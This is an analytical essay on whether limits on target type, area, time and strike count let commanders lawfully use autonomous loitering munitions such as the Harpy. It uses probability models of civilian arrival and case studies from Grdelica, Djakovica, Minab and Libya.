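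Sari applies the four steps to the Harpy. The crew completes only the legal classification, by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and setting how closely a signal must match. The weapon does at least part of the other three steps when it matches a signal and selects one transmitter. He considers the weapon's part small because the signal it detects is the feature that defines the category. He contrasts this with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, which can recognise targets by camera. Such a weapon relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so there are more ways for it to hit an object outside the crew's category.

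Even a radar signal is only a proxy for an enemy target, because it ordinarily reveals the type of radar but not its owner. If both sides use the same type, the signature database cannot distinguish the attacker's radars from the enemy's, so the commander has to keep the attacker's radars out of the search area.

Sari thinks his analysis leaves the ICRC with a dilemma, because the ICRC holds that people must make the legal assessments, but at launch they have no specific target to assess. Either no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, which a few scholars accept but the ICRC does not, or machines may carry out part of the assessment. Sari chooses the second option. Like Jensen, he finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves these tasks for people. He would let a machine perform them if it meets the legal standard and if human involvement is not feasible or would be too great a military disadvantage.

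In 2016, Moyes read the law in nearly the same way, as requiring a judgment about a specific objective at a specific time, but he reached the opposite conclusion about who may make that judgment. He called it an "abrogation of human legal agency" to claim that programmers can build this capacity into a machine. Still, neither thinks that approving a category is enough.

Sari is right that somebody or something has to confirm the individual target after launch. But this weakens the ICRC's position less than he suggests, because the ICRC already allows machines to do technical tasks. Sari replies that nobody can cleanly separate the technical from the legal. The separation seems clear enough for the Harpy, since comparing a signal with a database is a measurement and the crew has already decided what a match means in law. It would be much less clear for a weapon that had to work out whether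 a lorry was carrying soldiers.

He goes further on proportionality and overstates his case by arguing that the rule applies only once the weapon has chosen its target. He reasons that nobody can assess civilian harm or military advantage without knowing the actual target and its immediate surroundings. But a commander who knows that an area contains no civilians or civilian objects can conclude that no strike there will cause civilian harm, whichever radar the weapon hits, because the judgment covers every place in the area. The objection is stronger when conditions differ from place to place within the area.

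### A requisitioned vehicle and a radar

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Most objects that meet these conditions do so only for a while. The ICRC mentions a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. For the bridge, the attacker has to know what the enemy intends.

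The ICRC's clearest example is a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front. It is a military objective only while the army uses it for this purpose. Once the soldiers have got out and the owner has it back, it is a civilian object again. Its shape, engine heat and speed may be the same before and after its return, so a target profile built from these features could match it at either time. The profile would also match similar vehicles carrying civilians away from the fighting.

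Tight limits on area and time could in principle make up for this. If a reconnaissance team has watched soldiers board three lorries on a closed military road, a commander can be fairly confident that any lorry on that road in the next ten minutes is carrying troops. But in that case the commander has more or less chosen the three lorries already, and the weapon only has to find them. The commander loses that confidence if the search lasts an hour or covers a second road. The ICRC thinks it is difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that such objects are lawful targets for an autonomous weapon. This seems right for any search long enough to be worth automating.

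An air-defence radar, by contrast, is a military objective by nature. The ICRC groups it with tanks, fighter jets and warships, whose contribution to military action varies less with the circumstances. These objects are also easier to tell from civilian ones. For instance, a weapon that reacts to the sound and shape of a certain type of enemy submarine is less likely to strike a merchant ship.

This stability has exceptions, because the second condition still applies. If the attacker's own troops capture the radar and switch it on to test it, its signal is unchanged but destroying it no longer offers any advantage. The ICRC accordingly says only that one may classify such objects in advance "to some extent". But a commander can list these few exceptions before launch, unlike the many uses of a lorry.

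Human beings are at the other extreme, because a lawful target can become a protected person within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps protection from attack if the motive is personal gain, but loses it during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy. No setting made at launch can account for such differences, and limiting the search to a few minutes would not help much, because a person's status can change faster than that.

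The commander must know that the intended target is lawful and also judge what else in the area could match the target profile. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that attacks the heat of vehicle engines when the commander wants to hit armoured vehicles. If an area contains three armoured vehicles and nine civilian lorries, and the weapon strikes the first match it finds, the chance of hitting an armoured vehicle is only one in four, assuming that all 12 are equally easy to find. On an empty training ground, the same profile would match no civilian vehicles. The ICRC would call a launch among the lorries an indiscriminate attack, because the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. It would also call an attack indiscriminate if the commander launched without knowing what else could trigger the weapon.

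The Harpy's makers and testers can list the transmitters that could match its database, but only someone who knows the area can check whether any of them are there.

### Proportionality for a radar

Even if every strike hits an enemy radar, some may still be disproportionate. The Harpy's seeker may receive the same signal from a radar in a dry riverbed as from one beside a block of flats, but a strike on the second could kill the people who live there.

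The ICRC also counts indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. If the enemy has parked the radar next to a substation that supplies a hospital, the commander has to consider the patients as well, although the explosion would not reach them. The commander therefore has to know what the buildings and cables near each possible parking place are for, as well as how many people are there.

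The military advantage also varies. Suppose a radar covers the route that a group of bombers will take at three in the morning. Destroying it at two may save several aircraft. By five the bombers are home, and if the commander plans no further raid, destroying it gains much less. The hope that its destruction might prove useful one day does not count, because the law requires the advantage to be concrete and direct. The radar and its surroundings have not changed, and just as many people are asleep beside it, so the same strike could be proportionate at two and excessive at five.

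The commander can foresee this particular change. But IAI describes no setting for ending a Harpy's search early, so the crew might have to time the launch for the fuel to run out at about the right moment, a clumsy way to set a limit of an hour or two.

### Weighing several strikes together

Destroying one of eight radars may gain an attacker almost nothing, because the other seven still cover the bombers' route, but destroying all eight lets the bombers through. If the commander had to weigh each strike in isolation, each might seem to gain too little to justify any civilian harm, even though together they gain a great deal.

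States have long argued about whether to judge military advantage strike by strike or across a whole attack. Ten of them, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that it is the advantage expected from the attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. The ICRC accepts this view provided the whole is a finite event with defined limits. For the ICRC, whether strikes may be counted together also depends on how they are related, for example on whether they all serve to destroy a single objective made up of several parts.

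Its example closely resembles the Harpy's intended use. A force launches loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. The commander may consider what each expected strike contributes to the larger attack. If there is no larger attack, the advantage of each strike counts separately, as when a commander sends up eight Harpies on a quiet day to hit any radar that happens to transmit.

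The commander may take the wider view when judging the advantage, but the ICRC still expects the commander to assess the proportionality of each strike. This implies that seven harmless strikes in open country cannot make up for an eighth beside a school. The commander may value the eighth strike more highly because it completes the destruction of the network, but must still weigh that value against the harm at the school.

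This arrangement answers only part of Moyes's worry about large attacks. The larger the attack, the more military advantage a commander can claim for each strike, and the more civilian harm will seem acceptable. Someone who treated every radar as a step towards winning the war could justify almost anything. Requiring a finite event rules out that extreme, but it doesn't specify whether the event may last one night or two weeks.

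Autonomous weapons complicate this judgment because the commander does not know how many radars will transmit. If six of the eight stay silent, the Harpies may destroy only the other two and leave the network largely intact. That outcome would not make the two strikes unlawful, since their lawfulness depends on what the commander could expect at launch. But a commander who expects most of the radars to stay silent cannot value each strike at an eighth of the advantage of disabling the whole network. The bombers may still get through, because radars that crews keep switched off for fear of the Harpies cannot guide missiles. That benefit comes from having the Harpies overhead, and it does not make destroying the other two radars more valuable.

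### What target type leaves to area and time

A well-chosen target type can alone establish what kind of object the weapon is meant to attack and that such objects are normally military objectives. Lawyers can work this out long before a mission, and the answer is the same in a desert as in a city, but only for objects that are military by nature. The target type does not establish both points for a requisitioned lorry, and it establishes neither for a person.

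Whether something else in the area matches the profile depends on the place, and whether a strike would be proportionate depends on both the place and the hour. The commander can deal with both questions by looking for the worst strike that the limits allow. Suppose the map shows that a radar truck could park on open ground, in a farmyard or next to a school. The commander then considers a strike at each place, on the least valuable type of radar in the database and at the hour when destroying it would gain least. If a strike beside the school would be excessive, the commander can exclude the school from the area, search only at night when the school is empty, or remove the less valuable radars from the database. If none of this is enough, the commander has to use a different weapon.

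This test may be stricter than the law requires, because it combines the worst place with the least valuable radar even if no such radar is near the school. But a commander who launches a Harpy without knowing where the radars are usually has no grounds for ruling out that combination. A crew that fires at a known radar can instead weigh that radar's value against the people around it.

The test becomes easy only if no civilians or civilian objects are within reach of any possible strike and no indirect harm is foreseeable. The expected harm is then zero, and the commander no longer needs to know the military value of each radar, as long as destroying it offers some definite advantage. This is the main reason the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to such places.

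The first premise of the argument for limits therefore holds only under certain conditions. A person can judge a class of strikes in advance if the target type keeps its legal status, nothing else in the area matches the profile, and even the worst strike would be acceptable. The commander has to know that these conditions hold across the whole area, and drawing a boundary does not provide that knowledge. Article 36 likewise notes that limits on space and time make it possible for people to have adequate information, but that somebody still has to obtain it. A commander who draws a small box around an unfamiliar village has less ground to learn about than one who draws a large box, but still has to find out who lives there.

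## How knowledge at launch goes out of date as area and time grow

A commander who checks every possible parking place in a search area learns who was there at the time of the check, but the weapon may strike hours later. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) consider "the continuing validity of the user's assumptions" fundamental to whether an attack is lawful. They expect the consequences to become less predictable as the time and distance between decision and strike grow, depending on the weapon and its surroundings. The simple calculations below use rates and densities invented for illustration to give a rough idea of how much less predictable.

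### The chance that someone has arrived

Suppose an enemy radar could park beside a farm track. The commander looks at the place through a drone's camera, sees nobody and launches at once. Civilians come to the empty site at a rate a of 0.1 per hour, or once every ten hours on average. They leave at a rate b of 0.5 per hour, so a visit lasts two hours on average. The chance that someone is there t hours after launch is

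a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)t))

The fraction a/(a+b) is the long-run share of time that people are at the site. On average, the site is empty for ten hours and then occupied for two, so the share is 2/12, or about 17%. The part in brackets starts at zero, because the commander saw an empty site, and rises towards one. The chance that people are there is therefore about 4% after 30 minutes, 12% after two hours and 17% after nine hours, the upper estimate of the Harpy's endurance.

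The risk levels off after a few hours because what the commander saw then barely helps predict whether civilians are present. If the commander had seen a family at the site, the chance of finding civilians there nine hours later would be 17.0%, compared with 16.6% if the site had been empty. The gap between the two forecasts equals e^(−(a+b)t), which measures how much the forecast still depends on what the commander saw. It is 74 percentage points after half an hour, 30 after two hours, 3 after six and less than half a point after nine. From then on the commander is relying on the average for the area, which someone who knows the district could have supplied without a drone.

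Relying on an average may be lawful, because proportionality concerns expected harm. If visitors come in groups of six, the expected number of people at the site is about 0.26 after half an hour and one after nine hours. A commander might accept even the higher figure to destroy a valuable enough radar, and would then control the risk in Himmelreich's sense. But the commander would need to know the average, and would be making a judgment about the district more than about the site.

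A time limit can reduce the risk considerably. If the strike is equally likely to come at any moment before the limit, the average chance of civilians being at the site is about 14% for a nine-hour search and 4% for a one-hour search. These figures assume that the commander looked at the site just before launch. If the drone's pictures were already six hours old, the one-hour search would take place in the seventh hour after they were taken, when the chance is about 16%, and the limit would achieve almost nothing. A time limit should therefore run from the last observation of the area, although a weapon's timer can only start at activation or later.

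### What a larger area adds

The expected number of civilian objects that match the target profile equals their density times the area. At a density of 0.001 per square kilometre, an area of 100 square kilometres contains 0.1 such objects on average, and an area of 1,000 square kilometres contains one.

Jacques (2002), at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, calculates the risk of false attacks by munitions that search an area and attack what they recognise, in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*. He multiplies the density of lookalikes by the chance that the weapon mistakes one for a target, which gives a rate α of false attacks per square kilometre. If the lookalikes are scattered at random, the chance of searching an area A without a false attack is e^(−αA). If there are 0.001 lookalikes per square kilometre and the weapon attacks every one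 it meets, the chance of no false attack is 90% in 100 square kilometres and 37% in 1,000.

The actual number of lookalikes varies around the average. If the average is one, there is a 26% chance of two or more. Jacques criticises simulations that use the same number in every run.

Jacques works through the case of a munition that can attack only once and searches 50 square kilometres for a single target. His formula gives it a 98% chance of reaching the target before attacking something else at a rate of 0.001 false attacks per square kilometre, 79% at 0.01, but only 20% at 0.1. Jacques was mainly concerned with wasted munitions, but he notes that the same method can estimate harm to civilian vehicles.

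A larger area can lead to more wrong strikes without making each strike more likely to be wrong. Suppose there are 0.01 enemy radars and 0.001 civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, and the weapon finds both equally easily. With ten radars for every lookalike, each strike has about a 9% chance of hitting a lookalike, whether the area is 100 square kilometres or 1,000. A single Harpy is mainly more likely to strike something in the larger area. But if the commander sends enough Harpies to hit every radar and lookalike, the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 0.1 in the smaller area to 1 in the larger. A cap of two strikes would keep that number below 0.2 in either area.

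This reasoning works only if the extra ground is like the original ground. A commander who widens the search because a particular radar has moved adds more lookalikes but no more radars. By Jacques's formula, the chance that the weapon attacks a lookalike before the radar then rises from 5% to 37% as the search area grows from 100 to 1,000 square kilometres.

Density also varies within most large areas. *Information-Driven Collaborative Autonomy for Heterogeneous UAV/UGV Teams* (2026), a paper on drones and ground vehicles that search together, treats target density as varying from place to place and sums it over the area. The same calculation works for civilian lookalikes. If an area consists of 990 square kilometres of desert with 0.0001 lookalikes per square kilometre and a town of 10 square kilometres with 0.2 per square kilometre, the expected total is about 2.1, of which two are in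 the town. Excluding the town removes 1% of the area and 95% of the expected lookalikes, while excluding half the desert removes only about 2% of them. Where the commander draws the boundary can therefore matter much more than how much ground it encloses.

The commander also needs a reliable figure for the density. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, a US Air Force thesis on similar munitions, takes it from "readily available battlespace intelligence". That may be reasonable for military vehicles, but intelligence about civilians is worse. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes information about civilian populations and infrastructure as often inaccurate or incomplete. (CNA is a research organisation that works for the US military and is separate from CNAS.)

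If the commander believes there are 0.001 lookalikes per square kilometre but the true density is 0.003, the chance that 1,000 square kilometres contain none is 5%, rather than the expected 37%. In 10 square kilometres, the same mistake lowers the chance only from 99% to 97%. Limiting the area therefore gives some protection against the commander's ignorance, which is perhaps the best arithmetical reason for doing so.

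### Market days, evacuations and decoys

The arrival formula assumes that civilians come and go at steady rates, but in wartime they often move in waves. If a village holds a market every Thursday, its square may be empty at six that morning and hold 200 people at eight. A rate averaged over the week would not show this surge, although a commander who knows about the market can avoid Thursdays. A curfew can also help, because few people arrive while it is in force.

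An evacuation is harder to plan for. Suppose that civilians fleeing the fighting fill every road in the search area on one day in 50. Averaged over time, the chance of finding them at a given spot on a road is only 2%. But on that day almost any strike on a road would endanger them, and if the commander had launched eight Harpies, all eight might do so. The 2% average is accurate, but it doesn't show that the bad outcomes would happen together.

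The weapons' errors can also be linked. Jacques expects munitions that fly the same path in the same direction to be fooled by the same objects. The earlier figure of a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong strike among eight Harpies is based on the assumption that errors are independent. If they are linked, missions with no mistakes and missions with several both become more likely. Jacques recommends varying the routes and angles of approach. This probably helps less when a weapon identifies targets by radar signal than by camera image, because the signal's characteristics stay much the same from any direction.

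An attack can also change how civilians move. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* describes a pattern in Afghanistan where forces struck a target again after the first strike failed to destroy it. The second strikes harmed people who had come to help, because the forces had not adequately estimated civilian harm for the second attack. A group of Harpies launched together could also harm rescuers if two radars were parked close to each other and the second weapon struck 20 minutes after the first.

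Random scatter is a particularly poor model when the enemy reacts. A radar crew that expects Harpies can move next to a clinic before switching on, or set out decoy transmitters. Ten decoys in an area of 100 square kilometres would raise the expected number of matching objects that are not radars from 0.1 to 10.1. Decoys in open country would only waste Harpies, but one beside a block of flats would draw a warhead there. An average for the area doesn't predict where an enemy will deliberately place radars or decoys, so the commander still has to consider the worst strike the limits allow.

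### How fast information expires in practice

Nobody seems to have published a measured rate at which estimates of civilian harm go out of date. The most relevant evidence comes from CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. In most of them, the forces had not expected any civilian harm. Sometimes the estimate had correctly found no civilians in the area, but civilians later moved in unnoticed, as in the arrival model.

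CNA lists people and vehicles entering the target area undetected among the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. In these cases an operator was watching, but noticed them too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon away. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which makes new arrivals easier to miss. An operator's knowledge of the area can therefore go out of date within moments, even while the operator is still watching. CNA studied attacks that harmed civilians, which leaves out the many estimates that stayed accurate, so we can't tell from these incidents how often this happens. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* mentions one precaution, using a second drone to scan the surroundings for new arrivals at the time of the attack.

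The known location of an air-defence site can go out of date within hours. According to The Economist, Russia attacked 75% of Ukraine's stationary air-defence sites from the air in the first 48 hours of its 2022 invasion, but hit only a tenth of the mobile ones. Ukraine had dispersed its air defences within hours of the attack, while Russian military intelligence needed two days, and sometimes much longer, to get target information to a command centre in Moscow and have a strike carried out. Zabrodskyi et al., in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute, judge that Russian weapons proved largely effective, so faulty weapons are probably not the main reason so few mobile sites were hit.

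These numbers suggest that knowledge of a mobile radar's position can become useless within hours, though they can't be used to calculate how fast this happens, since Russia may never have known where some of the mobile sites were. The possibility that a radar will move so soon gives an attacker a strong reason to use a Harpy, but each time the radar moves, different civilians are near it.

Information about buildings usually stays accurate for longer, but a database can keep it long after it has become wrong. On 28 February 2026, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. According to preliminary findings of a US military investigation, reported by the New York Times (2026), officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data. The building had once been part of the military base next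 door. It appears to have become a school between 2013 and 2016, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. In the same article, a former senior defence official says that once analysts have entered a target in such a database, they may not review it again until someone considers a strike.

Several people or systems could have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note that nobody saw. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports, adds that the analyst used a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven, their targeting software, to flag outdated information.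 Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data. CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites unnamed sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), called the use of such intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

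The planners in this case chose a fixed point, and a Harpy would not have dived at a school that had no radar. But a Harpy's crew may depend on similar databases to know what is beside each place where a radar could be parked. The Tomahawk was in the air for a few hours at most, and shortening its flight would not have corrected information about the building that was at least nine years out of date.

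### Why no single figure fits both open sea and a city

The table applies the arrival formula to four kinds of place. In each, the commander has just seen that nobody is there. The 1% threshold is only for comparison and does not come from the law.

| Place | Average time before civilians arrive | Average stay | Share of time with civilians present | Chance of civilians after two hours | Longest time before the chance exceeds 1% |
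|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, far from shipping lanes | 1,000 hours | Two hours | 0.2% | 0.1% | Never exceeds it |
| Deserted village to which residents are returning | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 91% | 0.2% | Ten hours |
| Farm track | Ten hours | Two hours | 17% | 12% | Six minutes |
| City side street | Ten minutes | Two minutes | 17% | 17% | Six seconds |

A one-hour limit would be needlessly strict at sea and far too loose in the side street. Although civilians are present at the farm track and in the side street for the same share of the time, an observation of the street goes out of date 60 times as fast. In the village, an average over several months would be badly misleading, but an observation made in the morning is still useful that afternoon. At sea, an observation goes out of date almost as quickly as at the farm track, but this hardly matters because the average risk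 is so low.

The permissible area varies even more. To keep the chance that the area contains any matching civilian object below 1%, the density of such objects times the area must stay below about 0.01. With 0.0001 matching vessels per square kilometre of sea, the commander could search 100 square kilometres. In a city with ten matching vehicles per square kilometre, the limit would be about 1,000 square metres, a square about 32 metres on each side.

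The density of objects that a weapon could mistake for its target depends on the target profile as well as the place. Jacques expects far fewer false attacks when a munition looks for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than when it looks for a command van around a highway intersection. A city may contain thousands of vehicles that match a heat profile but no civilian transmitter that matches the profile of a particular air-defence radar. A Harpy could search that whole city without mistaking anything for its target, but a strike on a real radar there could still kill people nearby. At sea, a ferry travelling at 20 knots crosses a search area 10 kilometres wide in about 16 minutes, so in a busy strait the commander's knowledge of the shipping might be out of date within half an hour.

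Boulanin and colleagues hold that the permissible duration and area depend on several factors, including the weapon and its location. They say planning assumptions are more likely to stay valid in places without civilians than among concentrations of civilians, where circumstances can change quickly. There, they argue, the user could not foresee the effects from planning assumptions alone and would need real-time supervision as well as limits on time and space.

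Armed forces can also change the setting. The ICRC reports that they use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, or take measures such as putting up barriers to keep civilians out. If guards at the farm track turn away nine out of ten visitors, the arrival rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per hour, and the chance that civilians are present after nine hours is about 2%. Without the guards, it is already 4% after 30 minutes. Keeping people out can therefore reduce the risk more than a much shorter search would. However, an attacker can seldom post guards around a radar deep in enemy territory, where a Harpy is most useful.

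## When civilians arrive or the situation changes after launch

Suppose a commander launches a weapon like the Harpy at noon to spend four hours searching 300 square kilometres for two types of air-defence radar. The commander has just checked every place where a radar could be parked, and at noon even the worst strike the limits allow would be lawful. The argument for limits depends on those facts staying true until the weapon strikes. In each of the five invented cases below, something changes after launch.

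If a mobile radar drives into a hospital yard and starts transmitting, it is still a military objective. The law forbids the enemy to shelter it there, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to patients. Because the hospital was already on the map at launch, the commander could have drawn the boundary to exclude it and a safe margin around it. The area limit then prevents the strike, provided the weapon stays inside the boundary. Published accounts of the Harpy mention no way to exclude a smaller area within the loitering area, so the commander might have to place the whole loitering area to one side of the hospital. An enemy who notices this may park more radars beside hospitals, which would leave the attacker with fewer targets but wouldn't kill patients.

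Refugees might stop to rest beside a missile launcher that carries its own radar, as many short-range air-defence vehicles do. No limit on where or how long the weapon may attack would reliably prevent it from striking the launcher while they are there. Refugees can stop anywhere along a road, and launchers use the same roads, so a boundary that excluded every road would also exclude most of the targets. A shorter search makes it less likely that refugees will be near a launcher when the weapon attacks, as the arrival model showed, but this could still happen in the first ten minutes.

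A civilian weather radar switches on after launch, and its signal is close enough to one in the database to count as a match. A narrower target profile or a boundary that excluded the radar would prevent the strike. But the commander has to know that the radar exists, and listening for transmitters before launch would not have revealed a silent one. The problem is partly that the commander did not know enough at launch, because the radar was already there.

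A ceasefire begins at half past two, in the third hour of the search. If the two sides announced the time before launch, the commander can set the search to end before then. If their leaders agree on it by telephone at two o'clock, the limits set at launch can't take it into account. The radar may be miles from any civilian, and lawyers could argue about whether destroying it still offers a definite military advantage. But the strike would break the agreement and might restart the fighting, so almost anyone able to stop it would do so.

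The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports that mines continued to cause civilian casualties during a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, in southern Ukraine, in October 2026. UN monitors recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in Kherson region while the ceasefire lasted. The ICRC classes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A mine stays within a very small area but may remain active for years, while a Harpy runs out of fuel within hours.

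In the last case, the crew abandons the radar and leaves it transmitting. The limits don't prevent the strike, and usually they don't need to, because another crew could take over the radar and destroying it still offers an advantage. The strike may kill fewer people than the commander expected. The case would be different if the crew had stayed beside the radar to surrender, because a seeker that detects radar signals cannot recognize a surrender.

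| Change after launch | Limit that would prevent the strike | What the commander must know at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Radar drives into a hospital yard | Area | Where the hospital is |
| Refugees stop beside a launcher | None, though a shorter search lowers the chance | Where and when refugees will stop |
| Civilian radar switches on | Target type or area | What the radar transmits, or where it stands |
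| Ceasefire begins | Time | When it will begin |
| Crew abandons the radar | None, but the strike usually remains lawful | Nothing more |

The table omits a cap on strikes because a cap only keeps several weapons from repeating a bad strike and cannot prevent the first one.

A defender of the limits could fairly say that the premise is too strict, because some facts can change as long as the commander allowed for those changes, as with the hospital. The ICRC's standard of reasonably foreseeable changes works in much the same way. But near a front line, a commander can foresee that refugees will be on the roads without knowing where they will stop. If a strike beside them would be excessive, the ICRC's standard rules out the launch, however carefully the commander has drawn the boundary.

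The ICRC adds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions. It expects those responsible to keep collecting information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A commander who sets good limits but then stops collecting information may therefore not have done enough, even if nothing goes wrong.

### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. The crew released a guided bomb from many miles away and followed it on a screen about five inches across. While the bomb was in flight, a five-carriage passenger train reached the bridge. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the pilot noticed movement with less than a second to go and could no longer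 divert the bomb, which cut a carriage in half. The aircraft came round again and the pilot aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and that bomb hit it too. The attack killed at least ten people and injured at least 15. A committee later reviewed the strike for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

How long the crew had to react is in dispute. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* cites a German newspaper report that NATO had shown journalists the cockpit video at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman told Amnesty that analysts speeded up the tapes because they had so many to watch. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who studied the footage, concluded that the crew had considerably longer to react than NATO claimed and had hit the train on purpose.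 The committee disagreed that the crew meant to hit the train, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train came into view only after the bomb had been released. It added that even on Wenz's estimate, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds. If we assume the train was travelling at 70 kilometres an hour, it would have covered about 136 metres in seven seconds. The bridge was only about 50 metres long, so the train could have been well outside a narrow picture of the aim point.

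The first bomb shows how quickly a defensible judgment can go out of date. The committee accepted that the bridge was a legitimate military objective, but the train appeared during the few seconds of the bomb's flight shown in the video. A nine-hour search leaves about 4,000 times as long for the situation to change as those eight seconds did.

But a person was guiding this bomb, so the case cannot show that an autonomous weapon would have done worse. If anything, it weakens the claim that a human watching the last few seconds is a dependable safeguard. It also cannot show how often such incidents happen, because the committee chose the ones that seemed most problematic.

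The second bomb is harder to excuse. By then the crew knew about the train and had time to reconsider while the aircraft circled back, but they attacked again. Amnesty criticised the decision to continue. The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless, though all advised against an investigation. People who can respond to new facts sometimes fail to, but the second attack still took a new human decision, which others could examine and condemn. If the crew had programmed a weapon to hit both ends of the bridge in turn, the second strike would have followed without anyone deciding to go ahead after the train was hit.

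The committee's account also has weaknesses. The committee relied mainly on public documents and did not speak to the people who carried out the campaign, and NATO answered its specific questions only in general terms. Public sources disagree even on how the crew guided the bombs. The committee calls them laser-guided, while the American deputy defence secretary described one as electro-optically guided, meaning it steered by a camera image.

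The people involved in an attack near Djakovica in Kosovo two days later had more time. A pilot saw what looked like military vehicles near burning houses, and NATO aircraft began bombing at about 11:10. At about 12:40, someone questioned whether Serb forces would travel in so large a convoy. At around 13:00, NATO suspended the attacks until it could verify the target. The columns of vehicles had included refugees on tractors and carts, and 70 to 75 people died. An American colonel later said that the air commander had told crews not to attack military vehicles mixed in with civilian ones, though it is unclear when he gave this order.

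Nearly two hours passed between the first bomb and the suspension, which is a poor result for human control. But people did notice that their assumption was doubtful and stopped the attack. A group of autonomous weapons launched at 11:10 to attack vehicles of a certain shape for three hours could have continued until 14:10, when the time limit would have stopped them regardless of whether refugees were present.

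### Loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

Strikes by loitering munitions should be better evidence than bombs dropped in 1999. Bode and Watts examined the use of these weapons in the Libyan civil war, the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh and the war in Ukraine up to early 2023. They found that armed forces appeared to have used them against people as well as equipment, and in cities. The implications for limits depend on who chose the targets, and the evidence on that is thin.

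The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, against militias a year earlier. In a 2023 post on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts read the report as describing an attack without human supervision. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission in full. But before the report, STM had advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement makes the panel's account possible but doesn't prove it, since a weapon that can select its own target may still have had an operator that day. STM also had a commercial reason to exaggerate the weapon's autonomy in its advertising and to play it down after the UN report.

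For Nagorno-Karabakh, the evidence points more towards human operators choosing the targets. Azerbaijan used the Harop, among other loitering munitions. If its crews followed the procedure IAI describes, a person picked each target from live video and ordered the dive. Footage of such strikes cannot confirm this on its own, because it shows that the aircraft had a working camera but not whether a person or a program selected the target.

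In Ukraine, Russia has used the Lancet-3, and Ukraine has used the American Switchblade. The Lancet-3 can attack various kinds of object, some of which may not be military by nature. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and could find mention of AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Wahid Nawabi, who runs the company that makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". His remark is about what the weapon might be able to do and doesn't show how Ukrainian crews used it.

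Bode and Watts concluded in June 2023 that armed forces did not appear to be using loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, mainly because most manufacturers say that an operator must authorise each strike. They also warned that much of what the public knows about these weapons comes from the companies that sell them. Their conclusion was reasonable at the time, but it is more than three years old, and drones have changed a lot since then.

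None of these accounts lets anyone compare what a commander knew at launch with what was beside the target when an autonomous weapon struck. The combat record of loitering munitions probably consists mostly of strikes that operators approved, so neither defenders nor critics of the limits can use it to support their case.

### Declaring an area empty

A commander can try to move civilians out of an area before attacking, or assume that they have left. American and South Vietnamese forces did both during the Vietnam War when they designated "free-fire zones", where troops and aircraft could fire without seeking clearance from local officials each time. In many cases, they had ordered the villagers to leave. But some villagers stayed, and others came back to tend their fields or to escape the bad conditions in refugee camps. Soldiers who assumed that no civilians remained treated the people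 they saw there as the enemy.

A free-fire zone resembles the limits on an autonomous weapon because in both cases someone approves an area in advance and nobody has to approve each strike. But in the worst uses of free-fire zones, anyone present was a target, while a Harpy attacks only when it detects a matching radar signal. Vietnam is therefore strong evidence against trusting a declaration that civilians have left, but weaker evidence against using a weapon that attacks only radars.

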